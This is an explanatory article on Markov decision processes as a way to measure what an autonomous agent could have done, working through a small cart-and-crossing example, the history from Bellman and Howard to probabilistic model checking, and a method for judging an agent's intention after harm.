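# Markov decision processes as a model of what an autonomous agent could have achieved

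## What a Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in surroundings it can influence but not fully control. The model lists the situations that can arise, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied chains of random events in which only the present situation affects the next one. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as when to inspect a machine. Engineers now use it to plan and verify the behaviour of robots, and it is the standard way to state a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

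The same model can help assess an autonomous agent's responsibility for an outcome by showing how much of it was within the agent's power. Suppose a delivery cart hits a pedestrian at a crossing, and the pedestrian ends up in hospital. The road may have been so icy that any cart would have hit the pedestrian, whatever its program, or braking two seconds sooner might have made a collision very unlikely. An MDP separates the agent's choices from chance, so an investigator can calculate how much a different choice would have raised or lowered the probability of the collision. An engineer can do the same calculation before an accident happens.

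### States, actions and transition probabilities

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use the model to judge agents after harm has occurred, and their definition is a spare one. An MDP has three parts, written together as (S, A, P):

- the states the world can be in, S;
- the actions open to the agent, A;
- the transition probabilities, P, where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For any action available in s, these chances add up to 1.

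They describe a state as "one way the world can exist", and it must include everything the agent could use to decide what to do. In their example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocked the view and cold weather had made the road slippery. Each state records the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking randomly reduces its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second; on the slippery stretch, braking may not slow it at all. The pedestrian also moves randomly, a metre at a time, with probabilities that favour using the crosswalk and avoiding the car. Even with positions in whole metres and only six possible speeds, the model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

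In this model, only the car makes choices. The pedestrian's steps count as chance, like the ice. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the choice of action to represent the decisions of a robot's or vehicle's controller, and probability to represent uncertainty in the environment, whether from people, noisy sensors or faulty hardware. In its simplest example, a robot on a small grid can choose to go east, in which case it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. These probabilities describe the effects of the floor and the wheels, and the model assigns no probability to the robot choosing east.

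The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. This is called the Markov property. In practice, the modeller must make it hold by including in the state whatever part of the past still affects what happens next. For a car, position alone is not enough, because a car that has been accelerating for five seconds will cover more ground in the next second than one that has just set off. Once the state also includes speed, knowing about those five seconds does not improve the prediction of where the car goes next.

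### A cart approaching a crossing

A much smaller model is enough to show how the calculations work. A cart is either Far from or Near a crossing with a person on it. In either state, the cart can brake or go. Two other states are final: Hit, in which the cart has struck the person, and Clear, in which the danger has passed.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Far | brake | Clear with probability 0.9, Near with probability 0.1 |
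| Far | go | Near with probability 1 |
| Near | brake | Clear with probability 0.6, Hit with probability 0.4 |
| Near | go | Clear with probability 0.2, Hit with probability 0.8 |

The table has only one row for braking in Near, so the modeller is assuming that braking there works equally well whether or not the cart has already braked in Far. If early braking overheated the brakes, the row would be wrong, and the modeller would have to split Near into two states, one with hot brakes and one with cold.

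A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The cart has two actions in each of two states, so it has four policies. The name "brake-go" means braking in Far and going in Near, and the other three policies are named the same way. The cart must get to Near before it can reach Hit, so the probability of Hit is the probability of reaching Near multiplied by the probability of then reaching Hit.

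| Policy | Chance of reaching Near | Chance of Hit once in Near | Chance of Hit from Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-go | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| go-brake | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| brake-go | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| brake-brake | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The last column gives reachability probabilities. A reachability probability is the chance of ever entering a chosen set of states under a given policy, and here that set contains only the state Hit. Braking early cuts the chance of a collision tenfold, while braking in Near only halves it, so a cart that brakes only early is a fifth as likely to collide as one that brakes only in Near.

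Once an analyst fixes the policy, no choice remains, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with set probabilities. Under brake-go, for instance, the cart passes from Far to Clear with probability 0.9 and to Near with probability 0.1, and from Near to Hit with probability 0.8 and to Clear with probability 0.2. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a thesis that takes the 2023 method further, gives the general rule, which also covers policies that choose at random. If π(s)(a) is the chance that policy π picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

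P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(s)(a) · P(s, a, s′).

A cart that tosses a coin in Far and always goes in Near reaches Near with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. It therefore hits the person with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is halfway between the figures for brake-go and go-go. Tossing coins can only give an average of the four figures in the table. More generally, Kwiatkowska and her co-authors note that no policy that randomises or remembers the past can beat the best simple policy at reaching a target.

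An MDP has no outcome probabilities until someone specifies a policy. Cano Córdoba's thesis states this formally: a probability space exists for the Markov chain that a policy induces, but not for the MDP itself. The question "How likely was the cart to hit someone?" is therefore incomplete without a policy. The probability could be 0.8, 0.04 or something in between, depending on how the cart behaves, and that range is the reason for using the model here.

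A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Under brake-go, three traces are possible: Far, Clear with probability 0.9; Far, Near, Clear with probability 0.02; and Far, Near, Hit with probability 0.08. Suppose the cart has hit someone and the trace is Far, Near, Hit. All four policies can produce this trace, so it does not establish whether the cart was reckless or careful but unlucky. It is still some evidence, because it is twenty times more likely under go-go than under brake-brake. A log of the actions would help, but only for the states the cart visited. If the cart braked in Far and went straight to Clear, the log would not show what it would have done in Near. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore assume that the investigator has the agent's policy as well as the trace. This is a strong assumption for a human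 driver, but less so for a machine, because an investigator can run its program again.

The cart also shows why probabilities are useful. Philosophers have long discussed the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing, which Harry Frankfurt stated in order to attack it. Several recent AI papers turn "could have done otherwise" into a test. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses one version, in which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the other agents did. In the paper's example, a car nears an intersection as the light turns yellow and collides with a lorry. The lorry driver is not responsible under this test, because nothing he could have done was certain to avoid the collision.

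Carry that test over to a world with chance in it, and it lets nearly everyone off. No policy guarantees that the cart avoids the person, since brake-brake still leaves a chance of 0.04. By the standard of guarantees the cart could not have done otherwise, and a go-go cart is in the same position as one with no brakes. Yet braking would have brought the chance of a collision down from 0.8 to 0.04. Most people would want a measure of power to register that difference, and the transition probabilities supply it. (The guarantee test suits the setting for which its authors chose it, in which the uncertainty comes from other agents' decisions and nobody has put numbers on them.)

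### Leaving out the reward

Most textbooks add a fourth part to the definition, a reward, which is a number that the agent receives for each step and whose expected total it should maximize. The reward is deliberately left out of the definition used here.

Suppose that the cart's owner loses 1 unit through delay each time the cart brakes, and 1 unit if it collides. Go-go then has the lowest expected loss, at 0.8 units. If a collision instead means a loss of 100 units, brake-brake has the lowest expected loss, at 5.1 units, and go-go has the highest of the four policies, at 80. The chance of Hit under each policy is the same in both cases. Rewards determine which policy a designer should prefer, and in reinforcement learning they shape the policy that the agent ends up with. What the agent was able to bring about depends only on the states, actions and transition probabilities.

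A second reason applies after an accident, when the investigator often wants to find out what the agent was aiming at. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat the agent's intentions as unknown at the outset. Writing a reward into the model as the agent's own goal would assume the answer.

Leaving out rewards also loses nothing mathematically. Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat rewards as an optional layer on top of an MDP, useful for quantities such as a device's energy consumption or the number of tasks a robot completes. The probability of an event can be treated the same way, as the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Methods that find the policy with the greatest expected reward can therefore also find the policy with the greatest, or least, chance of Hit. Rewards become relevant again for questions about performance, such as whether the cart delivers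 its parcels on time.

### From machine repair to model checking

The founders of the subject cared about performance. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) at the RAND Corporation, in connection with a problem of replacing industrial equipment. At each stage, a machine makes a good item, makes a defective one or breaks down, with probabilities that depend on its age. The state is a list of k numbers, one for each possible source of failure, giving how many items the machine has produced since someone last inspected that source. The owner can keep producing, inspect a source and replace the part if necessary, or replace the part without inspecting it. Inspections, new parts, defective items and breakdowns all cost money, and the task is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost.

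Bellman's tool was a recurrence, an equation that builds the answer for a long run out of the answers for shorter ones:

f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + Σ_j a_ij(q) · f_{N−1}(j) ].

Here f_N(i) is the best expected total over N stages from state i, b_i(q) is the immediate return from decision q, and a_ij(q) is the probability that q moves the system from i to j. For costs, the maximum becomes a minimum. Each decision balances its immediate return against the state it leaves the system in for the remaining N − 1 stages. By the paper's theorem, if every decision gives every next state at least some fixed positive probability, the best total grows in the long run in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The cart does not meet that condition, because it cannot leave the state Hit. A factory owner cares about the average over years of production, but an accident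 inquiry is about one run that has ended, and only the recurrence applies to both problems.

Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes through the mail-order catalogues of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. In a recollection first published in 1978, he describes a model with about 50 states and one transition each season. The reward was the profit from a transition less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of Sears's Addressograph system, and Howard says the system made the approach feasible. The best policy differed from the one with the highest immediate return. It raised predicted profits by only a few per cent, but at Sears that meant several million dollars a year. The results on the full set of customers came close to the prediction.

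Howard had found that policy by value iteration, which repeatedly applies a recurrence like Bellman's, on vacuum-tube computers. He suspected there was a more direct way, and after about six months of work he developed policy iteration. This method starts with some policy, calculates its value, changes the action in any state where another would do better, and repeats until nothing changes. He published it in his book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), using artificial examples because the Sears work was proprietary. Howard did not know of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration at the time, though he acknowledged that his adviser might have.

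Two years later, the statistician David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) set out the problem in a form that still looks modern. It has finitely many states and actions. Once a day, say, someone observes the state s, chooses an action a, and receives an income i(s, a). The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability q(s′ | s, a). Income that arrives n days ahead counts for βⁿ of its value, where the discount factor β is at least 0 and less than 1. Blackwell credits Howard with solving this problem and goes slightly beyond him in the harder case where β equals 1. According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell also proved in 1970 that if any optimal policy exists, there is one that depends only on the current state. Removing the income and the discount factor from the 1962 formulation leaves the (S, A, P) used for the cart.

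Computer scientists shifted the focus from income to events. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace this change to the 1980s, when researchers who wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct devised ways to compute the probability that a program meets its specification. Probabilistic model checking calculates such probabilities automatically, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues use it to obtain theirs. The choices in an MDP can represent very different things. In the analysis of communication protocols, they can be the order in which concurrent processes run, which nobody chooses in any ordinary sense. In computer security they are an attacker's possible moves, and in robotics they are a controller's decisions. The mathematics is the same in each case, and the modeller adds the interpretation that the chooser is an agent and that somebody should answer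 for its choices.

The cart's tables concern one outcome, one agent, a fully observable state and probabilities that everyone accepts, and critics object to each of these restrictions. Some researchers would measure an agent's power over many goals rather than one outcome. Others hold that responsibility depends on causation in the particular case, that is, on whether this collision would still have happened, with the same luck, had the cart braked. Another objection is that an agent can use only the information it has, and a cart with a dirty camera may not detect that it is Near. For outcomes that no agent produces alone, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the example of two autonomous vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. It divides responsibility by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory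 that gives each participant its average contribution to the result. The boundary between an agent and its environment is also debatable, since worn brakes could count as part of the cart or as part of its bad luck. Model checkers already have variants of the MDP for some of these cases, including partially observable models, stochastic games and models with uncertain probabilities. There is also practical disagreement about how much errors in the transition probabilities distort the result, and about whether the model suits agents built on language models, which have no ready-made list of states.

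## Ability as the range between the highest and lowest chance of an outcome

The cart's chance of hitting the person depends on its policy, but an engineer can verify the cart without guessing which policy it will follow. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes how to calculate the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all possible policies. These two numbers answer the question of what the agent could have done.

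Let T be the set of target states, which for the cart contains only Hit, and let Pr_π(s, T) be the reachability probability of T from state s under policy π. The two numbers are

p_max(s) = max over all policies π of Pr_π(s, T)

p_min(s) = min over all policies π of Pr_π(s, T).

If the highest and lowest chances of an outcome are equal, no choice by the agent could have changed how likely it was. If they are 1 and 0, the agent could have either guaranteed the outcome or prevented it. Most cases fall in between. Researchers who judge agents after accidents call the difference between the two chances the scope of agency.

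The bounds p_min and p_max cover policies that nobody thought to test. A million simulated runs of go-brake give no information about brake-go, whereas the bounds account for both. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, describes this as the main advantage over simulation in robotics and adds that the calculation produces an optimal policy as a by-product. That policy is important for questions of responsibility, because someone who claims that the cart could have cut the risk to 0.04 can also specify the policy that would have done so, which is to brake in both states.

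### Solving the cart by hand

Listing all the policies worked for the cart because it has only four. An MDP with thirty states and two actions in each has more than a billion. Bellman's recurrence avoids the list, and with the income removed it becomes a set of equations for the highest probability, with one unknown x(s) for each state:

- x(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can get from s to T;
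- x(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state.

For the lowest probability, the maximum in the last line becomes a minimum, and the second line applies to any state from which some policy is certain to avoid T.

In the cart's case x(Hit) = 1 and x(Clear) = 0. Braking in Near leads to Hit with probability 0.4 and going leads there with probability 0.8, so the highest value for Near is 0.8 and the lowest is 0.4. Far comes next, because its value depends on the value of Near:

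- highest: x(Far) = max(0.1 × 0.8, 1 × 0.8) = 0.8;
- lowest: x(Far) = min(0.1 × 0.4, 1 × 0.4) = 0.04.

These values match those for go-go and brake-brake in the earlier table. The same calculation also gives the policies, which take the action that produced the maximum or the minimum in each state.

### Value iteration and the linear program

We can work backwards by hand because the cart never returns to a state it has left. In a model with loops, the values can depend on each other, and a computer has to approach the solution in rounds. Value iteration starts by giving every target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it applies the right-hand side of the equations to the previous round's values.

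| Round | Highest, Near | Highest, Far | Lowest, Near | Lowest, Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

After n rounds, each entry is the highest or lowest chance of a collision within n steps. The entries for Far stay at 0 in the first round because the cart needs two steps to get from Far to Hit.

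With loops, the values may approach the answer without ever reaching it, and a small change between rounds does not guarantee that they are close. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a system that can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds or fails for good with equal probability. Always choosing the safe procedure is best, and its chance of success solves x = 0.6x + 0.3, which gives 0.75. Value iteration first gives 0.5, from the risky procedure, and then 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696. If the program stops once no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, it halts after 23 rounds with 0.74849 for the starting state, which is 0.0015 too low.

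The standard tools stopped this way for years. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) proposes running a second calculation alongside the first, to find the probability that the target has not been reached after k steps but still can be. For a fixed policy, the true value must lie between the first result and the sum of the two results, so the program can stop when the second is small enough.

The other classical method treats the equations as a linear program, that is, as the problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities. For the cart's highest probabilities, the program is to minimise x(Far) + x(Near) subject to

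- x(Near) ≥ 0.4 and x(Near) ≥ 0.8;
- x(Far) ≥ 0.1 · x(Near) and x(Far) ≥ x(Near).

The program has one inequality for each action in each state. These inequalities require each unknown to be at least as large as the probability any action achieves. Minimising the sum of the unknowns lowers each one to the highest achievable probability, which is 0.8 for both states. For the lowest probabilities, every ≥ becomes ≤ and the program maximises the sum, which gives 0.4 for Near and 0.04 for Far.

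The linear program has one unknown per state and one inequality per state and action, so its size grows in proportion to the model's, and any linear program can be solved in polynomial time. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, concludes that the highest and lowest reachability probabilities of a finite MDP can be computed in polynomial time. He adds that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Such problems probably gain little from being split among many processors.

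### States that need a graph search first

Give the cart a third action in Far, "wait", which leaves it in Far with probability 1. The equation for the highest probability becomes

x(Far) = max(0.08, 0.8, x(Far)),

and every number from 0.8 to 1 satisfies it. Waiting cannot make a collision more likely, so the right answer is still 0.8. Forejt and colleagues state the general rule: the highest probabilities are the least solution of their equations.

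The lowest probability is harder to compute. Its equation is now x(Far) = min(0.04, 0.4, x(Far)), which any number from 0 to 0.04 satisfies. A linear program that maximises x(Far) will return 0.04, but the correct answer is 0, because a cart that waits for ever never hits anyone. Value iteration returns 0 because it starts there and no update raises the value. The linear program returns 0 only if its input marks Far as a state from which the agent can avoid the target for certain.

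A search of the model's graph finds the states whose lowest or highest probability is 0 without any arithmetic. For the lowest probabilities, the search starts with a set R that contains only Hit. It adds any state in which every available action has some chance of leading into R, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states left outside R have a lowest probability of 0. Near joins R because both braking and going may end in Hit. Far stays out because waiting leads only back to Far, and Clear also stays out. For the highest probabilities, the search instead adds any state in which at least one action may lead into R, and only Clear stays out. Once the program sets the lowest probabilities of Far and Clear to 0, the equations for the lowest probabilities have a single solution.

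Similar searches find the states with probability 1. In another version of the task example, the system can reset itself after a failure and try again, so if it keeps trying it succeeds with probability 1, even though any one attempt may fail. Fixing these values in advance is optional, since only the target states need to be given the value 1, but Forejt and colleagues recommend it because it reduces rounding errors and usually saves time. The searches use only which transitions are possible, so a modeller who writes 0.3 for a probability that is really 0.4 will still get the right zeros and ones.

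### Why simple policies are enough

The definitions of p_max and p_min cover all policies, of which there are infinitely many, including those that choose actions at random and those that use the whole history. When the outcome is reaching a target in a finite MDP and the agent can see the state, randomness and memory cannot widen the range between p_max and p_min, so a cart with a longer memory could not have done better than 0.04.

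Choosing randomly between two actions only averages their values, so it cannot beat the better action. Remembering the past does not help either, because the Markov property means that what can happen after Near does not depend on how the cart got there. A way of continuing that is best on one visit is therefore best on every visit.

Katoen's proof can't pick just any action that attains the maximum in each state, as the waiting cart shows. When Far has its highest value, 0.8, going and waiting both look optimal, because going gives 0.8 and waiting leads back to Far. But a cart that always waits has no chance of a collision. The proof therefore first discards every action below the maximum, then picks one of the remaining actions in each state. The chosen action must have some chance of bringing the agent a step closer to the target along a shortest path, so in Far it is going. The resulting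 policy uses no memory or randomness, and it turns the MDP into a Markov chain whose equations have only one solution. The highest probabilities satisfy those equations, so the policy attains them.

A policy without memory is enough for reaching a target, but not for some other tasks. Katoen gives a case in which the agent must visit two places, a and b, from a state where one action leads towards each. A policy without memory always picks the same action in that state, so it visits both places with probability 0, while a policy that alternates succeeds with probability 1. A delivery cart with parcels for two doors has the same problem. The usual remedy is to record in the state which door the cart has already visited, so that a policy without memory is enough again.

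### From the lowest cost to a guarantee

Bellman and Howard looked for a policy that an owner would want to adopt. Computer scientists in the 1980s calculated the same maxima and minima, but treated the policy as something a program had to withstand. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) gives methods for computing the worst-case probability that a program reaches its goal states when it consists of several processes that toss coins and take turns under a schedule the programmer does not control. Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985) uses a Markov chain with additional states in which a scheduler picks the next move, and the choice may depend on the whole history. In this model, a program is correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler.

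Vardi's method took time triply exponential in the length of the specification. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, reduced this to doubly exponential and showed that no method can do fundamentally better in general. The time their method takes grows only with the square of the program's size. They considered these growth rates acceptable because programs tend to be long and specifications short.

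Requiring correctness with probability 1 is too strict for a cart on an icy road, because no program can guarantee it. By 1995, some temporal logics, which are formal languages for statements about what happens over time, could express numerical bounds on the probability of an event. Algorithms could check these statements in time polynomial in the size of the system, even when the system's behavior depended on both chance and choices left open.

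PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker develop, and Storm are now widely used to compute these probabilities. In PRISM, the user enters Pmax=? [F "Hit"] to find the highest probability of eventually reaching Hit, and Pmin=? [F "Hit"] to find the lowest. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say the approach has spread over 25 years because different kinds of random behaviour are easy to model, the logics are flexible and the tools are stable.

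A typical safety requirement is that the chance of collision is at most 1 per cent under every policy. To check it, the tool computes p_max. If p_max is at most 0.01, the requirement holds for every policy, including policies that contain bugs. A requirement can also include a deadline. In the talk *Probabilistic Model Checking: Advances and Applications*, Parker (2018) gives the example that once a trigger occurs, deployment must follow within 20 time units with probability at least 0.999.

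The cart has a p_max of 0.8, so it fails the 1 per cent test. If the manufacturer adds a device that overrides the controller and always brakes, a crude form of shield, brake-brake is the only option left and p_max drops to 0.04. The cart would then pass a 5 per cent test but still fail the 1 per cent test. Because the original p_min was already 0.04, no software could have met the 1 per cent standard. Meeting it would require better brakes or a warmer road.

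The claim that every policy keeps the risk below 5 per cent depends on p_max, while the claim that some policy does so depends on p_min. The original cart satisfies only the second. A regulator who must approve a vehicle without trusting its program wants the first, but a court asking whether the vehicle could have been safer wants the second.

When the range is used to measure an agent's ability, the modeller has to be careful about which choices to leave open. Forejt and colleagues list several uses of open choice unrelated to an agent's decisions, such as modelling components whose behaviour is unknown and parts of the design that the modeller has left vague. An engineer who doesn't know how the pedestrian will move can leave the pedestrian's steps open too. The worst case then covers the pedestrian's worst behaviour as well as the cart's, so the guarantee is stronger. But the range is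 now too wide to measure the cart's own power, because part of it comes from the pedestrian's choices.

### What the tools can handle

Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give over a billion states. Baier and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality, and much of the research they survey consists of ways around it.

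Models with about a million states have been solvable for some time. On a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, Forejt and colleagues used value iteration to solve a network protocol with 1.87 million states in about 17 seconds. A protocol for reaching agreement among several processors took more than six minutes, despite having only 166,000 states, because the values needed about 70,000 rounds to converge. The car-and-crosswalk model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues has 120,000 states, which makes it similar in size to the agreement protocol.

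Regularities in a model can make it much smaller. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the children's game Orchard, in which players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. Storm can store the transitions in a 946-node decision diagram, a compressed graph in which repeated parts appear only once. It can also merge states that behave identically, which cuts the number of states by 95 per cent without changing any answer.

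The players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. With the best choices, they win with probability 0.631. Storm also computes conditional probabilities. If the raven gets within one step of the orchard, the highest chance of winning is 0.320. The same approach works for expected values. The game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on the players' choices, so they have little influence over its length.

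Value iteration can need exponential time in the worst case, unlike linear programming, but it solved more problems in a comparison published in March 2026. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, tested the main algorithms on 80 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Plain value iteration in the model checker Storm solved 74 problems correctly but gave five wrong answers, while the best linear-programming solver managed 47. Optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound and then checks it, solved 77 in Storm with none wrong. The paper recommends value iteration, optimistic or plain, as a sensible default.

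Part of the difficulty comes from asking about the chance of "ever" reaching a state. A discount factor like Blackwell's guarantees that each round of value iteration shrinks the remaining error by a fixed proportion, but verifiers leave it out because it would understate the probability of later events. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a collision two steps ahead would count as only 0.81 of a collision, and the cart's p_max would appear to be 0.648.

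A small test model in the guide shows how numerical error can mislead an assessment of ability. The model has two chains of states, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. In each state, the agent can either try to move along the chain, with an even chance of being sent back to the start, or jump straight to one of the two ends at random. The true chance of reaching the target ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on the agent's choices. With chains of 20 states, plain value iteration returned 0.247 for the lowest chance and 0.500 for the highest. On long enough chains, policy iteration and most of the linear-programming solvers returned about 0.5 for both. Anyone relying on the second set of results would conclude that the agent's choices made no difference, when they could have doubled or halved the chance of reaching the target. Storm's exact arithmetic gives the correct range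 but takes longer.

### Policies that no agent could find

Even an exact calculation can overstate an agent's ability. Suppose the cart could cut its own power by sending a six-digit code that nobody had given it. One of the million possible codes works, so one of the policies in the model sends it, and p_min falls to 0. Hardly anyone would say that the cart was able to avoid the collision this way. The definition depends only on whether a good policy exists, not on how the agent could have come to adopt it.

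A milder version of the problem arises whenever the agent cannot see the whole state. Volk and colleagues alter the Orchard game so that someone removes fruit at random before play begins, and the players do not know how much is left on each tree. A player who could see the trees would win with probability 0.666, compared with at most 0.660 for one who cannot. The gap is small because knowing how much fruit is left seldom changes the right choice. It may be much larger for a cart that cannot tell whether it is Near.

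An optimal policy can also look harder to find than it is. For the ordinary Orchard game, Storm returns the policy as a table with an entry for every state, and condensing it into a decision tree with the default settings produced 15 layers. Volk and colleagues then allowed more suitable tests in the tree, such as whether there are more apples left than any other fruit. Within a minute, the search found a small tree that amounts to a rule a child could follow: pick whichever fruit has the most left. Before holding an agent to p_min, an investigator would therefore do well to extract the policy behind it and check whether that policy is more like the fruit rule or the six-digit code.

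## Judging an agent after harm by its scope of agency and intention quotient

From the highest and lowest chances of a collision, an investigator can see what the cart could have done with the right program. After an accident, the investigator also needs to know where the chance of a collision under the cart's actual program fell between those two values. The trace alone is not enough to determine this, since a careful cart and a reckless one can both produce the trace Far, Near, Hit.

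Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their 2023 method to distinguish intentional harm from negligent design and from accident. They think it plausible that the makers of intentionally harmful agents should meet a higher standard of accountability. Criminal courts already make similar distinctions between people. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) lists the usual grades of fault, which are acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and asks how anyone could define a model's mental state. Programmers of some older AI systems wrote the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions into the code, where an investigator can read them. Machine learning produces a policy without such entries, so the investigator has to infer the agent's intentions from its behavior.

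Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" narrowly, to mean a set of states that the agent plans towards. If an ideal agent that knows the MDP exactly intends to reach Hit, its policy must maximise the probability of reaching Hit from every state. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, explains why real agents fall short of this: training may end too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained on a model that differs from the investigator's. The method therefore measures how close the policy comes to the maximum. The researchers claim that this provides evidence of intentional behaviour but not proof, since an agent acting at random could behave the same way by luck.

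### Two numbers for each state

The investigator first chooses a comparison set, which contains the policies against which to measure the agent's own. Now p_max(s) and p_min(s) cover only the policies in that set, and p_π(s) is the chance of reaching the target under the agent's own policy π. The scope of agency is

σ(s) = p_max(s) − p_min(s),

and the intention quotient is

ρ(s) = (p_π(s) − p_min(s)) / (p_max(s) − p_min(s)).

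The quotient is 0 for a policy that makes the outcome as unlikely as possible and 1 for a policy that makes it as likely as possible. With all four policies in the comparison set, the cart's scope is 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76 at Far and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 at Near. A go-brake cart has a 0.4 chance of a collision from Far, so its quotient there is 0.36 / 0.76, or about 0.47. At Near it brakes, which minimizes the chance of a collision, so its quotient is 0.

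To judge a whole trace, Cano Córdoba and colleagues take the plain average of the scope over its states. For the quotient they take a weighted average, with the scope as the weight, so that a state counts for more if the agent had more influence there. The weights cancel the denominators, and the result simplifies to

ρ(τ) = Σ (p_π(s) − p_min(s)) / Σ (p_max(s) − p_min(s)),

where both sums run over the states of the trace τ. This is the risk that the policy added above the minimum, as a share of the most that any policy could have added. For go-brake it is (0.36 + 0) / (0.76 + 0.40), or 0.31.

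| Policy | Quotient at Far | Quotient at Near | Quotient over the trace | Chance of Hit from Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go-go | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| go-brake | 0.47 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| brake-go | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| brake-brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Brake-go has a higher intention quotient over the trace than go-brake, although it is only a fifth as likely to hit anyone. In this trace, early braking failed to keep the cart out of Near, where brake-go takes the worst available action. The quotient over a trace describes how a policy acts in the states that occurred, so it can rank two policies differently from their overall danger.

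A simpler measure would be the probability of the outcome itself. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) watch an agent run, count how often it takes each action and what follows, and calculate the probability that it will fulfil a given goal. They attribute an intention to the agent when this probability passes a threshold that the user picks, such as 0.5. If the road were so icy that every policy gave the cart a 0.8 chance of a collision, the raw probability would pass that threshold, but the scope would be 0 because no policy could have made a difference. The raw probability is therefore a poor measure for blame, though it is the right one for predicting what an agent will do next, which is a large part of what Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want. Their method also needs only observations, whereas calculating a range requires probabilities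 for actions that the agent may never have taken.

### From the numbers to a verdict

Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the minimum scope for a verdict at 0.5. If the scope is high enough, they treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases there is not enough evidence. The cart's average scope over Far and Near is 0.58, so go-go counts as intentional, brake-brake as non-intentional, and the two mixed policies remain undecided.

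*Towards Responsible AI* calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. It also suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, since a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and a civil claim usually requires much less. The analogy is loose because a standard of proof concerns how likely an accusation is to be true, and the quotient is not the probability that the agent had an intention. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 selects policies closer to the maximum but does not help rule out an innocent explanation for them.

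When the evidence falls short, the investigator adds varied scenarios, which are invented traces close to the real one. The calculation then runs again on each new trace, and the investigator compares the averages over all the traces with the same thresholds. This continues in batches until there is a verdict or the number of traces reaches a limit. In a poster about the method, Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it as asking what the agent could have done differently and how it would have behaved in different situations. Model checking answers the first question and varied scenarios answer the second. (What would have happened in this same run, with the same luck, is a separate question that neither answers.)

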